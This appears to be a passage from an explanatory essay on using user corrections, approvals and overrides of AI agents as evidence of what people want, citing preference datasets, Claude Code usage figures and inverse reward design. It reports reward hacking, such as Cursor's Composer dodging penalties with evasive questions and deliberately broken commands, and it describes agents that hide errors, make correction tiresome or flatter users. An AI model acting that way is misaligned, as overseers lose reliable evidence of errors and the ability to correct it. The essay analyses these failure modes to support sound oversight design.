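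A floor can also go directly into the training objective. Latham and Moharrami (2026), in *Offline Constrained RLHF with Multiple Preference Oracles*, maximize the average reward of the main population, minus a penalty for moving away from a reference model, subject to

average reward of the protected group ≥ J_min

where J_min is the floor. They also explain why comparisons alone can't determine whether a group has reached it. If every score for the protected group rises by 10 points, the differences between scores stay the same, and so do all the predicted choices. The data fit equally well, but the group may now be above the floor. The developer needs either an absolute question, like the "acceptable or not" in comfort surveys, or a floor defined relative to an existing model. And since the floor applies to an average over all requests, good answers about recipes can make up for bad ones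 about religion.

*Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) describes another approach, *distributional preference learning*, which predicts a range of scores for each answer instead of one number. This distinguishes an answer that everyone rates 7 out of 10 from one that 70% of people rate 10 and 30% rate 0, though both average 7. A designer could use these predictions to reject answers that many people hate, even without knowing who those people are.

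### What the raters were offered

*Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models* (2026), a review of the field, warns that no training method can recover options that raters never saw. A comfort survey that offered only 22, 22.5 and 23°C would not show that some people want 26°C.

Zhang, Milli and colleagues (2025), in *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture*, found this problem in the answers developers normally collect. They surveyed 15,000 people in nationally representative samples from the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India. Each person saw 20 everyday requests, such as for writing help or travel tips, and chose among four answers to each. Three of the answers differed in the values they expressed, for example traditional, secular or a balance of the two. The researchers then gave the same requests to 21 language models and placed people and models on the same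 two scales of values.

People's scores were widely spread in every country, but the models' English answers clustered in one corner, which contained only 41% of the people's scores. When a model generated four answers to a request, none of them expressed the less common values in 60 to 80% of cases. Asking one model to write four answers with diverse values raised the share of sets with at least one traditional answer from 15% to 60%. Zhang and colleagues used this method to collect and publish 233,319 comparisons.

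*The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (2024) links ratings to individual people. Its 1,500 participants from 75 countries described their backgrounds and what they wanted from an AI model, then rated answers in conversations on topics of their choice. They gave 68,371 ratings on a scale from "Terrible" to "Perfect", so researchers can check whether a group is satisfied as well as which answer it prefers.

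Two years later, *PRISM-X* (Kirk, Liu and colleagues, 2026) brought back 530 of these people to test whether a model trained on their own ratings suited them better. Each person talked to four models without knowing which was which. People preferred the personalized model to an off-the-shelf one, but it was barely better than a model trained on everyone's pooled ratings. So collecting ratings from a diverse group may give most of the benefit without personalizing the model for each person. However, the experiment used a small model with 8 billion parameters, and a small average gain could still include a large gain for a few people.

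### OpenAI's 80%

Developers can also ask the public about the written specification itself. In OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025), about 1,000 people in 19 countries read requests where the right behaviour is debatable and ranked four possible answers to each. OpenAI had a reasoning model rank the same answers according to its Model Spec. On average, people agreed with the model's ranking about 80% of the time. Most of the disagreements concerned political or sexual content and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories. OpenAI drafted changes based on the disagreements, then adopted some and rejected others.

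This happens to be the same percentage that ASHRAE requires, and it has the same weakness. It could mean that everyone disagrees with one ranking in five, in which case the specification may suit them all fairly well, or that a fifth of the people disagree almost every time, in which case it doesn't suit that fifth at all. OpenAI focused on shared preferences and left disagreement between participants to later research. It published the data, so others can calculate agreement by country or age, but every participant had to read English, and most of the 19 countries had only a few of the 1,000 participants.

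The answers led to changes in the written rules, as they would in a good comfort survey. But the exercise had no pass mark and set no limit on how badly the rules may fit any one group.

### How often people interrupt an agent

People correct agents far more often than they answer surveys. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) analysed millions of interactions, including use of Claude Code, the company's coding agent. At the time, users had to approve each action by default, but they could switch to approving everything automatically. A turn is the work an agent does between a user's message and the next time the agent stops.

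| | Newer users | Experienced users |
|---|---|---|
| Sessions with everything approved automatically | about 20% (under 50 sessions) | over 40% (by 750 sessions) |
| Turns the user interrupts | 5% (around 10 sessions) | about 9% |

So experienced users give the agent more freedom and also stop it more often. Anthropic's explanation is that new users check each action beforehand, so they rarely need to interrupt, while experienced users let the agent run and step in when something goes wrong. That is plausible, but people who stay for 750 sessions may have been different from the start, or may give the agent harder work. In any case, the higher interruption rate doesn't mean the agent serves experienced users worse.

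Claude also classified the reasons for 500,000 interruptions. In 32%, the user was supplying missing technical context or a correction. In 17%, the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much. In 7%, the user had enough help to continue alone, in another 7% the user wanted to do the next step themselves, and in 5% the user's requirements had changed. Like a thermostat override, an interruption is therefore only sometimes evidence of a wrong objective.

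Interruptions are also only a small share of corrections. *SWE-chat* (Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2026) collected almost 18,000 sessions with coding agents from developers who had agreed to publish their logs. Users interrupted the agent in 4.5% of turns and pushed back in some other way, such as by reporting a failure, in 45.7%, so counting only interruptions would miss about nine-tenths of the corrections. Yet a language model rated 87.5% of the sessions at least 50 out of 100 for success, so frequent correction is often a normal part of getting the work done. These developers are early adopters, and others may behave differently.

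People usually write down what they want from an agent, which gives its log a big advantage over a thermostat's. *SWE-WhatIf* (2026) uses this in its labelling instructions, which distinguish correcting the agent, interrupting it and changing the approach because of what it did from simply giving the next task. Even a question counts as a correction if it casts doubt on the agent's choice.

What users say when they correct an agent still needs interpretation, because the agent may have done exactly what the original request said. *When Users Change Their Mind* (2026) lists interruptions in which people add to a request, fix a mistake in it or withdraw part of it. In *Modeling Distinct Human Interaction in Web Agents* (2026), some people asked an agent to buy toothpaste without naming a brand and only realized that they cared about the brand when they saw what the agent had chosen. The agent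 had followed its instructions, and the correction showed that they were incomplete.

### Treating a correction as evidence

Inverse reward design, which Dylan Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proposed in 2017, starts from the assumption that a written objective is incomplete. An agent using it treats the objective as evidence of what the designer wants, collected under the conditions the designer had in mind:

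P(true goal | written goal) ∝ P(written goal | true goal, test conditions) × P(true goal)

The symbol ∝ means "is proportional to". The first factor on the right is high if the written goal would have produced good results, judged by the true goal, in the conditions where the designer tested it.

Suppose a manager writes "stay between 20 and 24°C and save energy" for an office where a separate fan supplies fresh air at a fixed rate. The objective works well there whether or not the manager cares about fresh air, so the agent can't tell from it which is true. If the agent later gains control of the ventilation, it should still consider both possibilities. A cautious agent would leave the air supply alone or ask, while an agent that took the objective literally would close the dampers to save energy.

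Corrections add evidence about a person's goals. In a common model, a person chooses a correction with probability proportional to e^(β × gain), where the gain is how much the correction improves the result, measured against the person's goal, and β is how reliably they choose the best correction. The agent works backwards from the correction to the goals that would make it likely.

Suppose a user asks a coding agent to fix a login bug, and the agent also tidies the surrounding code. At first the agent considers it equally likely that the user wants the smallest possible fix or would welcome the tidying. Users who want the smallest fix interrupt 30% of the time, while those who welcome the tidying interrupt 5% of the time.

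- If the user interrupts, the chance that they want the smallest fix rises from 50% to 86%.
- If the user doesn't interrupt, it falls to 42%. It would take about six silent turns to cancel out one interruption.
- If both kinds of user also interrupt an extra 10% of the time for unrelated reasons, such as slowness, an interruption raises the chance only to 73%.
- If users read only one turn in ten, silence lowers the chance only to 49%, which is almost no evidence.

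These numbers depend entirely on assumptions about how people behave. If the agent assumes its user reads everything, but the user reads almost nothing, it will take silence as agreement and become confident in the wrong goal.

### Errors that nobody feels

A person in a cold room feels cold without checking anything, but the user of an agent may not notice an error for months. Baumann and colleagues scanned the code in their dataset for security flaws. Sessions where the agent wrote more than 99% of the final code introduced about 3.8 times as many flaws per line as code that people wrote themselves. Users still kept 65% of the agent's work in these sessions, compared with 56% when they wrote code together with it. Users' corrections can show whether the program did what they wanted on the screen, but are poor evidence about its security.

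Anthropic also reports that the longest 0.1% of turns in Claude Code grew from under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes between October 2025 and January 2026. A user has much more to check after an agent has worked for 45 minutes than after it has worked for one minute.

### Approval as a habit

Someone who tolerates 22°C has felt the temperature, but a user can approve an agent's action without reading it. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* calls this approval fatigue. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), users approve 97% of the agent's requests to act but reject 39% of its proposed plans. Users evidently have objections, but they mostly raise them when they have a whole plan to judge.

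Most of those actions are probably harmless, so a high approval rate doesn't prove carelessness. Anthropic therefore had 1,053 paid testers work with the agent and replaced one request in each session with a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6% of the testers refused it. The refusal rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more requests. An automatic check blocked 89% of the same commands. Anthropic was arguing for the automatic check. The testers also had no project of their own to lose, so real users may be more careful. These caveats don't explain the decline within a session as easily.

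We can use these figures to estimate how much an approval reveals. Suppose one command in 100 is dangerous, and people approve 86.4% of dangerous commands and 97% of safe ones. The chance that a command is dangerous then falls from 1% to 0.9% after an approval and rises to 4.4% after a refusal. A refusal is therefore useful evidence, but an approval is almost none. An agent that counted every approval in its favour would accumulate thousands of approvals that are each very little evidence of safety.

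The default setting matters too, as it does for thermostats. In August 2026 Anthropic began making the automatic check the default for most individual and team subscriptions. Users now see far fewer approval requests as a result, so approval counts from before and after the change aren't comparable.

### When the agent changes what people want

Office workers who spend years at 22°C come to expect it, and an agent can influence its users much faster. *Constructive Alignment* (Kanwal and Tran, 2026) argues that preferences have several layers, from passing wants to goals, identity and values, and form partly through interaction. It cites research in which people came to value an option more after choosing it, mostly when their initial preference was weak. A user who accepts an agent's suggestion for lack of a better idea may therefore prefer it the next time.

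A correction made in the moment also reflects the first layer more than the others. In Kirk and colleagues' experiment, training on people's ratings made models more likely to flatter users, agree with them and seek a relationship with them. People rewarded these behaviors in short conversations. The experiment didn't test the long-term effects, but an agent that flatters its users would probably get fewer corrections whether or not its work was good.

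The adaptive comfort model uses outdoor temperature, which a building manager can't change. An agent's developer could similarly look for evidence that the agent has little influence over, such as whether a program still works three months later or what people who have never used the agent think of its output.

### Rewarding an agent for fewer overrides

An office thermostat gains nothing when people stop touching it, but a trained agent may. If training rewards it for a low override rate, the agent can earn the reward in several ways. Leaving aside overrides that have nothing to do with errors,

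override rate = error rate × share of errors noticed × share of those that users correct

| Agent | Errors | Noticed | Corrected if noticed | Overrides | Errors among actions nobody overrode |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 20% | 50% | 80% | 8% | 13% |
| Makes fewer errors | 10% | 50% | 80% | 4% | 6% |
| Makes errors harder to see | 20% | 25% | 80% | 4% | 17% |
| Makes correcting tiresome | 20% | 50% | 40% | 4% | 17% |

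The last three agents get the same reward, but only one of them has improved. The other two outcomes can happen without anyone intending them, because training reinforces whatever lowers the count.

Something similar has happened with Cursor, a commercial code editor. The company behind it trains its coding model, Composer, on real users' reactions and can release a new version every five hours. Jackson, Trapani and colleagues report in *Improving Composer through real-time RL* that, in a comparison with the previous version, dissatisfied follow-up messages fell by 3.13% and the agent's edits survived 2.28% more often. But the model also learned to avoid penalties. Because it couldn't be penalized for code it didn't write, it learned to put off risky edits by asking the user questions. Earlier, it had learned to issue deliberately broken commands on tasks it was likely to fail, because the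 engineers were discarding examples with broken commands.

### Audit or reward

The developer can instead use the override record as an audit, studying when and why people correct the agent. A person then decides whether to change the specification, the agent or nothing. In the toothpaste example, that person might add a rule that the agent asks about brands before buying. Rewarding the agent for fewer corrections might lead it to always buy the most popular brand, which would reduce complaints but leave the same people dissatisfied.

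An audit can also combine the override record with other measures. Among Anthropic's staff, human interventions fell from 5.4 to 3.3 per session between August and December 2025, while the agent's success rate on the hardest tasks doubled. Together, these figures are decent evidence of improvement, though the fall in interventions alone could have meant that people had stopped checking. *SWE-Together* (2026), a test for coding agents, reports both whether an agent's code is correct and how many corrections the agent needs. But its users are simulated, and Kirk and colleagues found that simulated users predicted individual judgements poorly.

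The main objections to auditing are speed and scale. Nobody can read millions of corrections, and a team that revises its specification every few months will leave known faults in place while users keep running into them. Jackson and colleagues argue that real users are harder to fool than a simulated test and that each attempt to cheat works like a bug report, and their product did improve by their own measures. Auditing can also create bad incentives. A company that releases whichever version gets the fewest overrides is still selecting for a low count, only more slowly than training would.

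Inverse reward design is a compromise, because the agent learns from a correction without being penalized for it. An agent that understood why its user was silent would gain nothing from hiding an error, since it wouldn't treat silence as approval when the user couldn't see the error. But the agent would need an accurate model of when people notice errors and bother to correct them, and judging by the figures on approvals, a simple model would probably be badly wrong.

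The Composer case is stronger evidence for auditing than its developers suggest. They caught the evasive questions by monitoring how often the model edited code, and only then repaired the reward. Training on user reactions is easier to defend when errors show up quickly, as they do with a program that won't run, and when the developer keeps a separate measure to check those reactions against. It is much riskier for security, medical advice or anything else where a satisfied user may be wrong.

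Checking a random sample of the actions that nobody overrode provides a good separate measure. In the table, the improved agent and the two that suppress corrections all have an override rate of 4%. If careful reviewers checked 200 of each agent's remaining actions, they would expect to find about 13 errors for the improved agent and 33 for each of the other two. The reviewers would need more time than the testers who clicked through permission requests. They should also record which users each error affected, so that the company can check its floor for each group. The results have to stay out of the reward, or training will start to favour errors that the reviewers miss too.
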